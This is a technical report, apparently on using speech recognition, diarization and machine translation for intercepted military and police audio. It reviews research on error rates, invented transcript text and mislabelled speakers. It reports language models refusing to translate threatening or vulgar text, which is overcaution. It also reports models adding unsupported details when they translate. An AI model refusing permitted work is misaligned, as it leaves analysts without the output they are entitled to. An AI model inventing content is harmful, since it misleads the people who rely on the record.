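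In *The RATS Collection*, Graff, Walker and colleagues (2014) describe playing telephone conversations in Levantine Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and other languages through eight radio links between opposite ends of an office and recording the results. Twenty listeners rated English samples from 1 (less than half understandable) to 5 (all of it). The average was 2.6 on the worst link and 4.7 on the best. Two links with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the usual measure of quality, could preserve very different amounts of phonetic detail, so a vendor who quotes only that ratio has not described how hard the audio was.

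In some ways the test was easier than real interception. The speakers were chatting on the phone, not shouting into a radio, and the radios never moved. For the keyword task, the team deleted the transcripts of any passage that a radio had cut off, and rejected keywords of fewer than three syllables. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the RATS results about how systems handle a short word that has been clipped, such as the Arabic *lā* ("no" or "not").

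Even so, the error rates were high. Ng, Hsiao and colleagues (2014), in *Progress in the BBN Keyword Search System for the DARPA RATS Program*, reduced the word error rate on Farsi from 70.2% to 57.6%. Their best rate on Levantine Arabic was about 66%, after training on 484 hours of RATS audio. They also noticed that the lowest error rate is not the best goal for search. On audio this bad, a recognizer tuned for that goal leaves doubtful words out, and the search then misses them. So they tuned the Arabic system on a score that penalized deletions more and insertions less:

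weighted WER = (S + 1.3D + 0.3I) / N

The ordinary error rate rose from 69.1% to 72.4%. But in the larger part of the test, the system found 89.1% of the keywords instead of 86.9%, and it raised fewer false alarms at a fixed miss rate. The change is worthwhile if an analyst plays back every hit, but not if the analyst only reads the transcript, because it puts little penalty on extra words.

The US standards institute NIST went further and scored full transcripts of real emergency radio. *2017 Pilot Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluation* (Byers and Sadjadi, 2019) reports the first round of this series, known as OpenSAT. The test data included about an hour of radio and telephone traffic from a fatal 2007 furniture store fire in Charleston, South Carolina, in which stressed speakers raised their voices over noise. Teams had only half an hour of the fire recordings to develop their systems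 on, and some gave up. Four teams submitted transcripts, with word error rates from 86.5% to 112.5%. On Pashto telephone calls, eight teams had word error rates from 43.6% to 117.8%.

Detecting the speech was much easier than transcribing it. The best team scored 0.02 on the fire recordings, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Software could detect when firefighters were talking but got most of the words wrong, a combination that makes a recognizer such as Whisper prone to inventing text. The detection scores exclude the half second after each stretch of speech, which is where squelch bursts usually fall.

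These figures predate Whisper, and current recognizers would almost certainly do better. Later rounds used simulated emergency communications, and NIST planned to use only these in its 2020 round. *The SAFE-T Corpus* (2020) describes over 300 hours of audio from 115 people solving problems together in a game.

*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) compares Whisper with human listeners. The researchers had a synthetic voice read car license plates in the NATO alphabet (Alfa, Bravo, Charlie). They passed the audio through a codec for emergency radio or one for mobile phones and damaged it with bursts of bit errors. Twenty-nine people heard each recording once. At the mildest setting, the large Whisper model did about as well as the people. In every other condition people did significantly better,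 and the gap grew as the bursts got longer.

This test cannot show how often Whisper invented text, because the researchers' program replaced each odd word in the transcript with the closest word in the NATO alphabet. This smoothing turned badly damaged words into valid letters.

Speech recognition can work well on a familiar channel such as air traffic control. Zuluaga-Gomez, Motlíček and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications*, reached an average word error rate of 7.75% on four collections. The task is easier because pilots and controllers use set phrases, mostly in English, and developers have transcribed recordings to train on. Soldiers who use slang on a captured frequency offer none of these advantages. Accents cause difficulty even in aviation, a problem that *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control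 Communications* (2025) tries to address.

### Covert recordings for court

Police bugs and military listening devices produce similar audio, and some lawyers hope software can settle what an indistinct recording contains. Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, tested whether it can, using 44 seconds of a band rehearsal. Four people spoke at different distances from a phone, sometimes over each other and over instruments. One of the speakers had verified the correct 116-word transcript. Loakes compared 14 attempts by eight commercial systems.

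The best attempt, by Whisper in June 2023, had a word error rate of 50%. Google's service rejected the file, which is safer than returning a false transcript. Some of the errors were fluent inventions. Sonix, another service, transcribed a question about a hand signal as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" One Whisper attempt turned a question about a drum fill into "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" Both sentences sound like real conversation, and a detective might well believe the one about the court.

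People struggle with this recording too. In a related experiment that Loakes describes, the best 11 of 40 transcribers got between 50% and 62% of a section right. So the comparison does not show that a person would have recovered everything.

Results also changed with the software version. In March 2023, Whisper transcribed only 21 words, all correct and all spoken by the one woman in the group. By August it was producing more words than any other system, but its error rate was slightly higher than in June. An earlier test by Loakes, *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role* (2022), used the same rehearsal and found that one product, Descript, got about 96% of a clear recording right but only 1.7% of the rehearsal. Results from one short recording and 2023 products cannot be used to rank today's systems, but they show buyers that accuracy on clear speech predicts very little about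 accuracy on bad audio.

### Military intercepts

Companies already sell machine transcription of military radio. *A new era of warfare*, by the American software company Primer, describes how the company's models transcribed and translated Russian radio traffic, labelled the speakers and marked the times of orders. In the company's example, the output showed two soldiers who were lost and confused. The vendor chose this example, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the software gets an order wrong.

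The Russian army appears to be less advanced in this area. It rates its own language processing at 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness and its signal analysis at 6 to 9, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

Deception makes accurate transcription more important. Russian troops know that Ukraine is listening and routinely transmit false information, according to The Star's *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (2024). An operator listening to the audio may notice that a man sounds as if he is reading from a script, but a clean transcript omits that clue.

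### Raw or denoised audio

Removing noise from a recording before transcribing it can make the transcript much worse. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) recorded 500 mock medical consultations and added hospital noise, short sounds such as beeps, or steady hiss. They ran four speech recognizers on the audio with and without a denoiser called MetricGAN+. MetricGAN+ turns down each frequency at each moment by a computed amount, and its developers trained it to raise a score of how good speech sounds to people.

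Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recognizer and noise, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. With loud hospital noise, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. Transcripts of recordings without added noise also got worse. This is probably because the denoiser removes some speech along with the noise, while recognizers trained on noisy audio can already cope with much of the noise.

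The test covered only one denoiser and no radio distortion, and it counted word errors without separating inventions from other mistakes. Some evidence conflicts with its result. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested Whisper on people whose speech is unclear because of poor muscle control. Cleaning the audio helped with some speakers, but not with those who were hardest to understand. Cleaning generally brought no further gain once Whisper had been fine-tuned on such speech.

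The safest default is therefore to transcribe the raw recording and make a denoised copy only for people to listen to. Operators should also check whether the receiver already removes noise, as one RATS receiver did, distorting the tone of the voices. File compression also affects accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. In Loakes's June test, Whisper's error rate was 50% on an uncompressed file and 57.6% on an MP3 of the same audio, but in August the MP3 did slightly better.

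### Other choices for the operator

Tuning a speech recognizer is worth the effort when the same language and type of radio keep coming up. In the hospital test, the recognizer tuned for Indian medical English had the lowest error rates, although the company that developed it also ran the test. Tuning can reduce accuracy on other kinds of speech. In the study of unclear speech, fine-tuning greatly improved Whisper on impaired speakers but made it much worse on typical speakers in one of two collections. An agency that lacks transcribed radio traffic for tuning can copy the RATS method and replay transcribed telephone calls through the types of radio it expects to intercept.

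A recognizer that transcribes dialect accurately may still handle noise badly. *Sada-ASR* (2026) presents an Arabic recognizer that had the lowest error rate of twelve systems on 120 hours of speech, but its developers have not yet tested it on audio without speech.

**Segment length.** Much of a radio recording can be empty. *Open Range Pitch Tracking for Carrier Frequency Difference Estimation* (2021) describes a shortwave experiment between amateur stations across Europe in which only about 3.5 of 23.5 hours of audio contained speech. Cut into 30-second windows, that audio would average less than five seconds of speech per window, and Whisper invents the most text in long gaps. Cutting at the start and end of each transmission avoids the gaps, but a tight cut loses the first and last syllables. A two-second margin is probably a good compromise. When Zolkepli added two seconds of faint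 room noise to each side of spoken phrases, Whisper large-v3 recovered 68.5% of them, compared with 69.8% without the padding. Radio hiss is louder than that noise, so an operator should repeat the test with real hiss.

Whisper can detect the language automatically, but a three-second transmission contains little speech to judge from, and a wrong guess can ruin the transcript of the whole segment. Setting the language by hand prevents this but hides unexpected languages. If a Kurdish speaker joins a channel set to Arabic, the recognizer may simply output Arabic. It makes more sense to detect the language over a whole conversation, set it for every segment, and flag segments where automatic detection strongly indicates a different language. Matching the setting to the speaker's accent doesn't always help. On Loakes's Australian recording, Amazon's Australian setting produced just two words,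 while the American setting produced more, with many errors.

Many recognizers can save a lattice, which records the candidate words at each moment and a score for each. Searching the lattice can find a word that is missing from the final transcript. Combining different systems also helps. When Ng and colleagues did this for Levantine Arabic, the false-alarm rate at a fixed miss rate fell to 0.12%, from 0.82% for the best single system.

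Two or three transcripts of an important call, with the differences marked, are more useful to a reader than one. Loakes's transcripts differed at the drum fill, which would have warned a reader. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the same wrong phrase appeared in three transcripts from two products elsewhere in the recording. Asking a language model to merge the versions into one clean text would remove the warning.

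### How a failed transcript looks

Four signs are easy to check by machine:

- The text has more words than anyone could say in the time. For English, more than about five words per second of speech deserves a check. The limit should be lower for Arabic, which attaches "the" and some prepositions to the next word.
- The text switches to a language that nobody on the channel speaks.
- A stock phrase from video subtitles appears.
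- Words carry timestamps from a stretch where a detector found no speech.

Some programs produce timestamps by fitting a finished transcript to the audio, so their timestamps show where the program put each word and are not evidence that anyone spoke there. In the 2022 study, such a program matched words to drumming and laughter.

Consider a hypothetical 20-second transmission in Arabic, with six seconds of intelligible speech. The table gives everything in English.

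| Seconds | On the recording | Machine transcript | Linguist's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Key connects late | (nothing) | [start missing] |
| 1–4 | Clear speech | Send the trucks to the bridge | … send the trucks to the bridge |
| 4–9 | Voice fades, no clear words | The road is open and the men are ready | [unintelligible] |
| 9–12 | Second station talks over the first | and they will wait for you there | [two voices, unintelligible] |
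| 12–15 | Clear speech | before Friday, do you hear me? | before Friday, do you hear me? |
| 15–20 | Engine, then squelch burst | Thank you for watching | [no speech] |

The linguist could confirm only 12 of the 32 words in the machine transcript. But a detector would probably mark seconds 1 to 15 as speech, because someone is talking throughout, and that gives a normal rate of 2.3 words per second. The automatic checks would catch only the last line, a stock phrase timestamped where no one is speaking, and would let through the mentions of the open road and the waiting men.

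They would also miss the most serious error, the lost "not" at the start. A linguist might catch it from the grammar, because the clear part begins with *tursil*, the form that follows "not", whereas a plain order to send would be *arsil*. But the recognizer might write either word, and the English translation doesn't show the difference.

Better settings would help with part of this. Cutting the transmission at second 15, plus the margin, would remove most of the engine noise and perhaps the stock phrase. A second recognizer would probably produce different text for seconds 4 to 12, which would give the analyst reason to distrust those lines. No setting can restore the first syllable, so the transcript should mark the clipped start, and a linguist should listen to that part of the recording before anyone reports where the trucks are going.

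## Assigning the words to the right speaker

A transcript can have every word right and still attribute an order to the wrong speaker. Most speech recognizers output only words and their times, so speaker labels come from a separate diarization program.

### How software labels speakers

Many diarization programs work in stages, as Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*. A voice activity detector finds the speech, and a second program cuts it into stretches that should each contain one voice. A neural network then turns each stretch into a list of numbers that serves as a voice fingerprint. Finally, a clustering program groups similar fingerprints and labels the groups "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. Mistakes in early stages can cause errors in later ones. If a cut comes too late, for example, the stretch contains two voices and its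 fingerprint matches neither speaker well.

The speaker labels still have to be matched to the words. *DiarizationLM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rule, which assigns each word to the speaker whose speech overlaps it most or, if none overlaps it, to the speaker nearest in time. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) describes a speech-analysis framework that also assigns words by greatest overlap.

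Suppose one man asks, "Do we move on Friday?" and the other answers, "No, wait for my call." The recognizer places "no" between 4.1 and 4.4 seconds, but the diarizer puts the change of speaker at 4.3 seconds, 0.2 seconds late. "No" overlaps the first man's segment by 0.2 seconds and the second man's by 0.1, so the system assigns it to the first man, who seems to answer his own question in the transcript.

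The recognizer's word times are often estimates, so they can be wrong too. In a test on American phone calls from the Fisher collection, Wang and colleagues found that 5.3% of words were assigned to the wrong speaker. With a correct transcript instead of the machine's, the figure was 2.8%, which suggests that nearly half of the errors came from the transcript and its timing.

End-to-end systems replace the stages with one network that predicts who is talking at each moment. They can mark two people as talking at once, but many have a fixed number of speaker slots. Nvidia's Sortformer had four, and its successor has eight (Medennikov, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron 3 Diarization*). Hybrid systems run such a network on short chunks of audio and match speakers across chunks by voice fingerprint.

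Speech language models can label speakers themselves but have trouble keeping the labels consistent. Li, Tian and Watanabe (2026), in *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization*, tested one that handled each 30-second window separately, so "Speaker 1" could be a different person in the next window. A short demonstration would not reveal this problem, but over whole meetings the model's error rate was 66.3%, mostly from mixed-up speakers. Linking the windows by voice fingerprint cut the rate to 24.4%.

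These models also make more errors when there are more speakers and more overlapping speech. In *Who Spoke What When?*, Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026) compared VibeVoice, a language model built for transcription, with DiCoW, which runs a diarizer before a version of Whisper. They used a word error rate that also penalizes words given to the wrong speaker. On two-person interviews, the error rate was 16.3% for VibeVoice and 14.7% for DiCoW. On dinner parties with four people, it was 70.7% for VibeVoice and 36.8% for DiCoW. A third system, Voxtral, counted more than 50 speakers at some of the dinners.

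### What the error rate leaves out

The standard score is diarization error rate (DER):

DER = (missed speech + false alarm + speaker confusion) / total speech

All four quantities are in seconds. Missed speech is speech the system did not detect, false alarm is speech it reported where there was none, and speaker confusion is speech it attributed to the wrong person. When two people talk at once, each person's speech counts toward the total.

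If a call has 600 seconds of speech, and the system misses 18 seconds, detects 12 seconds of speech where there is none, and assigns 30 seconds to the wrong speaker, the diarization error rate (DER) is (18 + 12 + 30) / 600, or 10%. The DER would be the same whether those 30 seconds were 120 quarter-second slivers scattered harmlessly around the changes of speaker or a single passage that included the one sentence that matters, such as "I will drive the truck myself."

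Many telephone tests also do not count errors within 0.25 seconds of a true boundary, a tolerance known as a collar. The late boundary that moved "no" to the wrong man would not count as an error under that rule.

Buyers should therefore also ask for a score based on words. Word diarization error rate is the share of recognized words with the wrong speaker label. But it leaves out inserted words, so a system could invent a confession and attribute it to a real person without changing the score. Another measure, cpWER, counts insertions. It joins all the words given to each speaker, matches the machine's speakers to the real ones in the way that gives the fewest errors, and calculates the word error rate.

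### Results on calls and meetings

Medennikov and colleagues report some of the best recent results. The table shows their model's DER with delays of 30 seconds and about a third of a second, which is almost live.

| Recording | DER with 30-second delay | DER almost live |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls (CALLHOME) | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Meetings, headset microphones mixed together (AMI) | 9.3% | 10.1% |
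| The same meetings, one distant microphone | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office meetings, one distant device (NOTSOFAR-1) | 11.0% | 14.5% |

Only the telephone score uses a collar, which excludes errors close to speaker changes, so calls are not necessarily easier than meetings. The model also trained on other recordings from all three collections, so an agency should expect worse results on a line that was not in the training data.

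Results on distant microphones can be far worse. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested several diarizers on a single channel of audio. The best had a DER of 18.3% on the NOTSOFAR-1 meetings and 68.2% on dinner parties recorded in people's homes.

Scores also vary by language. Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested the commercial system PyannoteAI on telephone calls, where it scored 8.3% in German, 13.8% in Japanese and 14.3% in Spanish. They suspect that a lack of labelled training data explains much of the difference. They did not test Arabic or Pashto. *Indic DiarBench* (2026) provides about 108 hours of test audio in 22 Indian languages, including close and distant recordings.

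**Overlap.** The model that Li and colleagues tested had a DER of 12.3% where one person spoke and 46.0% where several spoke at once, mostly from missed speech, even with its windows linked. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) reports an error of 13.7% on AMI meetings, about half of it from missed overlapping speech. Telling the system how many people were talking at each moment reduced the error to 6.6%. When two people talk at once on an intercepted call, one is often objecting to what the other is saying, and the transcript may omit the objection.

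**Short turns.** Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that stretches under half a second accounted for less than 5% of the missed speech. But a short turn can matter more than a long one. A half-second "yes" is less than 0.1% of the speech in a ten-minute call, yet it may be a man's agreement to an attack. Such a short sound also makes the speaker harder to identify by voice.

**Similar voices.** These benchmarks do not sort their results by how similar the voices are. Clustering relies on differences between voice fingerprints, so it risks confusing speakers who sound alike, such as two brothers on a narrow telephone line. *Pushing the Limits of End-to-End Diarization* (2025) found that most of its system's errors on CALLHOME were speaker confusion.

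**Unknown number of speakers.** A diarizer can invent a speaker. In one Fisher call, the system used by Wang and colleagues divided the words of two people among Speakers 1, 3 and 4. DER may barely rise when this happens. When Medennikov and colleagues added a training penalty for invented speakers, the average error in the number of speakers fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per recording, while DER stayed the same. An analyst who sees a third speaker in a transcript should check the recording for a third voice before trying to find that person.

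### Labels guessed from the wording

Some developers give the transcript to a language model and ask it to correct the speaker labels. This can work because the words themselves can show where the speaker changes, as in "How are you I am good". After Wang and colleagues trained a Google model on Fisher calls, it cut the share of words assigned to the wrong speaker from 5.3% to 2.4% on other Fisher calls, and from 7.7% to 4.3% on CALLHOME. Without that training, the same model raised the Fisher figure to 12.0% and often deleted large chunks of text.

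Even a model trained to correct speaker labels can make them worse on unfamiliar conversations. In *SEAL*, Kumar, Paturi and colleagues (2025) trained one on the text of Fisher calls. It improved the labels on Fisher but made them worse on two other sets of telephone calls. They then gave the model the diarizer's confidence in each word's speaker, marked as low, medium or high, and prevented it from changing any words. The best versions reduced speaker errors by 24% to 43% across the three sets.

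The limits of wording are clearer in meetings. On a two-person call, ruling out one speaker identifies the other, but in a meeting the text seldom shows which of the others spoke. When Wang and colleagues trained a newer model on both calls and meetings, it raised the share of wrongly labelled words in four-person meetings from 15.7% to 17.6%. When it relabelled up to five words in a row, it corrected the labels of 585 words and made 397 wrong; for longer runs, the figures were 328 and 1,547. Accepting only the changes of five words or fewer reduced the error to 14.8%, below the original figure.

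A model that assigns speakers from the wording gives each line to the person most likely to say it, much as smoothing replaces an unusual word with a more likely one. Suppose a commander is talking to a driver, and an indistinct voice says, "Stay where you are until I call you." The model will probably choose the commander. If the driver said it, he may be more important than the analyst thought, and the model's wrong attribution has removed the evidence from the transcript.

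*From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) describes a system that asks a language model for the "most likely speaker label" only where the acoustic evidence is weak. This protects the clear stretches, but the model's guesses fall where the audio is least useful for checking them. A more cautious prompt in *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for policing, includes "unknown" as a label and instructs the model not to assign a role without enough evidence. A model may ignore that instruction, but the label at least gives it a way to avoid guessing. For intercepts, software should keep the diarizer's original label next to any correction, so that a linguist can see what changed.

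### Recognizing the same person in another call

Diarization labels apply to one recording only. Speaker 1 in Monday's call may be Speaker 2 in Tuesday's. To recognize a known person, software compares the voice in a recording with that person's stored voiceprint. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) defines the task as deciding whether a specified person is talking in a recording. Its tests use one side of each call, which largely avoids the need to separate the two voices. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) describes a test with about 60 seconds of speech for the voiceprint and 10 to 60 seconds for each comparison. An intercept with both speakers on one track may provide a much smaller amount of clean speech.

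A labelling mistake in one call can spread to others. If the diarizer attributes 20 seconds of a man's speech to his cousin, the software may build the cousin's voiceprint from both voices. It may then match the man's next call to his cousin, and if it adds that call to the voiceprint, the voiceprint will contain even more of the man's voice. Analysts could end up with the man's words in his cousin's profile.

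Vispute and colleagues tested eight systems on 129 office meetings with 12 people in total. The systems created between 14 and 75 identities for those 12 people, and between 21 and 124 after the team added noise. In a smaller test on 20 meetings, the team compared voiceprints made only from single voices with voiceprints that included overlapping speech. Including the overlap barely changed the error rate within each meeting, which went from 42.5% to 42.9%. But when each person had to keep one identity across all the meetings, it raised the error rate from 41.4% to 67.8%. An agency that checks its labels one call at a time could miss this problem.

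The comparison used recordings of English meetings, and one of the eight systems was the researchers' own product. Still, one of the product's rules seems worth copying. It matches a voice to a known person at a similarity of at least 0.5, but adds the new audio to that person's voiceprint only if the similarity is at least 0.7. The right thresholds for telephone calls will differ. Four of the five commercial services assigned each word to just one speaker, so a later program could not use their labels to identify which stretches to keep out of a voiceprint.

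Software can also try to identify people from their wording. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) found that transcription errors did surprisingly little harm to such methods, but warns against using them in forensic cases.

### Checks before a name goes into a report

The best protection is to record each end of a call on its own channel. The channel then shows which end a voice came from, even when both speakers talk at once. Researchers often give up this advantage on purpose. Kumar and colleagues, for example, used single-channel versions of the Fisher calls. Agencies should keep the channels separate through every conversion and transcribe each one on its own. Diarization is still necessary if two people share a phone. An echo can also put a faint copy of one speaker's words on the other's channel.

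Metadata can expose some mistakes. The phone numbers and the direction of the call show how many ends the call should have, and on a push-to-talk radio the start of a transmission usually marks a new turn. But a number identifies only a phone, and someone else may have picked it up. If the voice match and the phone number indicate different speakers, a person should listen to the recording rather than let software settle the conflict automatically.

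Many errors occur where the speaker changes, and replaying those moments takes little time. For any sentence that will go into a report, a linguist should listen to a few seconds before and after each change of speaker, along with any overlap nearby. Arabic verbs show whether the speaker is addressing a man or a woman, so they can reveal a swapped label when a man and a woman are talking. If the audio does not settle who spoke, the linguist should write "unknown male", as the translators in Qatar did, even when the software supplies a name.

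## Translating garbled speech and text without inventing meaning

Once a call has a transcript and speaker labels, a program translates it into English. The program normally receives plain text, with no sign of which words the speech recognizer guessed. Translation programs also invent content, sometimes even when the transcript is perfect.

### Why translators invent

Translation models, like recognizers, write one token at a time and fall back on the language prior. If the source is garbled or unlike the text the model learned from, the model tends to write whatever usually comes next in English. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes this problem for Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's main languages. Few Sinhala texts come with good English translations, so a model learns English very well but learns the link between the two languages poorly. It can then write an English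 sentence that depends little on the Sinhala and still give it a high probability.

The language prior can also add details to a clear sentence. In an example from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model translated "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese and added that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Chinese sentences about new gadgets presumably often mention a shop.

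During training, a translation model usually predicts each word of a human translation after being given the correct words before it. In use, it continues from its own output, so one wrong word near the start can make the rest of the sentence depart from the source.

### From unrelated sentences to two extra words

Detached output is fluent but almost unrelated to the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) includes an example in which a German sentence about the need for thorough inspections became a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An analyst who found that line in a translated letter might well report the writer as a militant.

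Machine translation systems can also get stuck in repetition loops, as Whisper does over hiss. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, a paper by Vasileva and Sim (2026) of the translation software company Language Weaver, shows an obviously wrong Italian output that repeats "aspetta" ("wait") dozens of times.

Partial invention is harder to notice because most of the translation is right. Vasileva and Sim put additions of a word or two in their own category. In their example, an English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation calls it North Korea's program. The guess may be correct, but *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that researchers who study summaries count any statement the source does not support as hallucinated, even if it is true. Intelligence work needs the same rule. Otherwise, an analyst could cite the document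 as evidence that North Korea was involved, when the name came from the model.

Sentence-level scores are too coarse for additions this small, so newer test collections mark the invented words. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) does this for 18 translation directions and also marks omissions. For *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional translators annotated 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs.

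Language models can also fail to translate at all. They may answer in the wrong language, repeat the source, explain it, or refuse. Vasileva and Sim observed refusals over vulgar language, threatening language and copyright. Analysts need to read intercepted threats, so an agency should test whether a model refuses to translate real ones before adopting it.

Some of these failures seem to occur because the model never starts the translation task. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on about 900 English sentences per language. It failed on 42.5% of the translations into Arabic, counting unfaithful, empty, refused and wrong-language outputs. The team then found features inside the model that were active whenever it was asked to translate. Strengthening one of them reduced the Arabic failure rate to 29.5%. In a test on Chinese,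 switching off a group of these features in one layer raised the failure rate by 48 percentage points. A model that refuses or paraphrases in English may therefore still be able to translate the sentence, so it is worth trying again with a clearer prompt.

### Experiments since 2018

The first well-known experiments deliberately caused models to fail. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), usually cited under co-author Katherine Lee's name, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues inserted an extra token into a source sentence and checked whether the translation changed beyond recognition. Many variants of the translation models of the time failed this test, and a simple search easily found failures. Training on altered sentences made these failures significantly less common.

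Raunak and colleagues investigated which sentences models mistranslate most easily after a small change. They trained models on different subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs and measured how much better the models translated a sentence if it had been in their training data. A large difference indicated that the models had memorized the sentence instead of learning to translate it. The team then took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random ones, and inserted common words at the start of each, one at a time. At least one insertion caused an unrelated translation for 51 of the memorized sentences, but for only one of the random ones. The gap shrank to 8 versus 4 under a stricter measure of memorization that counted only exact matches to the reference translation.

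The models were tiny by current standards, but the result is a reason to be careful with greetings, prayers and other set phrases. A model has probably memorized these, and a recognizer can easily put a stray word in front of them.

In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total. The type of mismatch determined the type of invention. When 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times with unrelated German ones, the model produced unrelated translations for 9 of 21 test sentences, and 8 outputs were exact copies of English training sentences. When 21 German sentences each appeared 1,000 times with different English ones, the model produced repeating text for 16 of them. A model trained without the mismatched pairs did neither.

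Almost none of this showed in the usual test score, BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The clean model scored 33.65 and the four damaged ones scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a translator does not invent content. Mismatched pairs also occur in real training data, and Whisper probably learned to insert subtitle credits from them.

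Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues repeated the damage test on much larger systems in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023). These included M2M-100, a family of conventional translation models that covers 100 languages, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The team added misspellings, capitalization errors or extra words to English sentences and translated them into 31 languages. Average failure rates stayed below 0.3% for every model, regardless of how much training data the languages had. ChatGPT mostly failed by using the wrong language, adding text or declining to translate. In one case it replied that it could not translate a sentence into Vietnamese because the sentence was in English.

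On undamaged text, the amount of training data mattered far more. The largest M2M model had no detected inventions in well-supported languages, but its invention rate averaged 11.2% in poorly supported ones. The median was 2.2%, so a few languages with very high rates raised the average. The medium-sized model's rate was lower when translating into English (2.3%) than out of it (4.1%).

The compact model SMaLL100 invented text in only 2.4% of translations for the poorly supported languages. It learned from the M2M family but trained equally on every language pair, and its decoder, the part that writes the translation, has 3 layers instead of 12. Guerreiro and colleagues think the smaller decoder forces the model to rely more on the source. This fits the explanation that inventions come from a strong language prior and a weak source, although the difference in training could also account for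 the low rate.

Current language models rarely invent text when they translate ordinary sentences in major languages. Wu and colleagues had four commercial models from 2024 and 2025 translate about 4 million English sentences each, into 11 languages. Three other models flagged suspicious outputs, and linguists confirmed 5,435 failures, about one in 3,000 translations. These failures include output in the wrong language as well as invented facts. The true number is probably higher, because the linguists checked only outputs that at least two of the three models had flagged.

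The team then gave these difficult sentences to 17 models, which failed on 33% to 84% of them. That range is not an error rate for normal use, because at least one model had already failed on each sentence. The effect of length is more relevant to radio traffic, since many radio messages have fewer than 50 characters. The failure rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts that short and lowest for those of 100 to 499 characters. Every translation was from English, so the figures may not hold for translation into English.

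### Language models and damaged text

A model can often identify a misspelled word because most of its letters are still there, but filling in a missing word means guessing from the surrounding text alone.

*Lius* (2026) presents a language model for translation into Kupang Malay, spoken on the Indonesian side of Timor. The model handled "emudian", a misspelling of the Indonesian word for "then", without trouble. When the researchers deleted words, it sometimes filled the sentence with unrelated people, including a wife. These single examples do not show how often either result occurs, but the deleted-word case is close to what an analyst would get from a call with dropouts.

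Models also invent content when the source is undamaged but in a language they handle poorly. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examines language-model translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, among others. For medical conversations, the models often invented the entire output. Some translations were on the right topic but did not match the source sentence. In others, the model built a new sentence around one word it had recognized. The second kind is a serious risk with intercepts, because if "bridge" is the only word a model recognizes, it may write a fluent sentence about a bridge, and a search for "bridge" will find it.

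Models sometimes respond to garbled text with a request for clarification. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), researchers scrambled the instructions so badly that people could hardly read them, but left the sentence to translate intact. Some outputs were error messages or requests for clarification. In others, the model repeated the instructions, tried to correct them or treated them as a cipher, often while also giving a translation. Models rarely ignored the errors and gave just the translation.

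That is mildly encouraging, but scrambled letters are easy to recognize as damage. A speech recognizer's errors are mostly correctly spelled words, so a translator has much less reason to ask about them.

### Smoothing

Smoothing can happen in translation even when every word of the English has some basis in the source.

Grammar causes some invented content. Spoken Sinhala often leaves out the subject, but an English sentence normally needs one. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke note that translators therefore insert a person the source does not mention. Arabic verbs usually show who is acting, but *tadhhab* can mean either "you go", said to a man, or "she goes". If static covers the rest of the sentence, a linguist would write both meanings. A translation program normally picks one, so the analyst reads either an order to a man or a report about a woman.

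Translators can also leave out a speaker's self-corrections, as dictation software does, and tidy up broken grammar. But broken grammar may show that the speaker is using a second language or that part of the message is missing.

Training encourages translation models to smooth over garbled text, because most of the translations they learn from are complete sentences written for publication, and few contain a mark such as "[unintelligible]". Standard tests also reward smoothing. In tests by Guerreiro and colleagues, a model got full credit if it correctly guessed the original wording of a damaged sentence and translated that well. This is appropriate for everyday translation, where people want their typing errors ignored, but in an intercept even a correct guess should be marked as a guess.

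Vasileva and Sim point out that a good human translator may spell out an acronym or rephrase something so that the reader understands it. Because such additions are legitimate, small inventions are hard to count. They identified added content in 22 of 197 English-Italian segments that translators had annotated with comments. Their company's quality-scoring software had rated some translations with additions as good.

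### Where doubt disappears between speech and English

A cascade uses two programs, a recognizer that transcribes the Arabic speech and a translator that translates the transcript into English. A direct system uses one model to go from Arabic speech to English text, as Whisper can.

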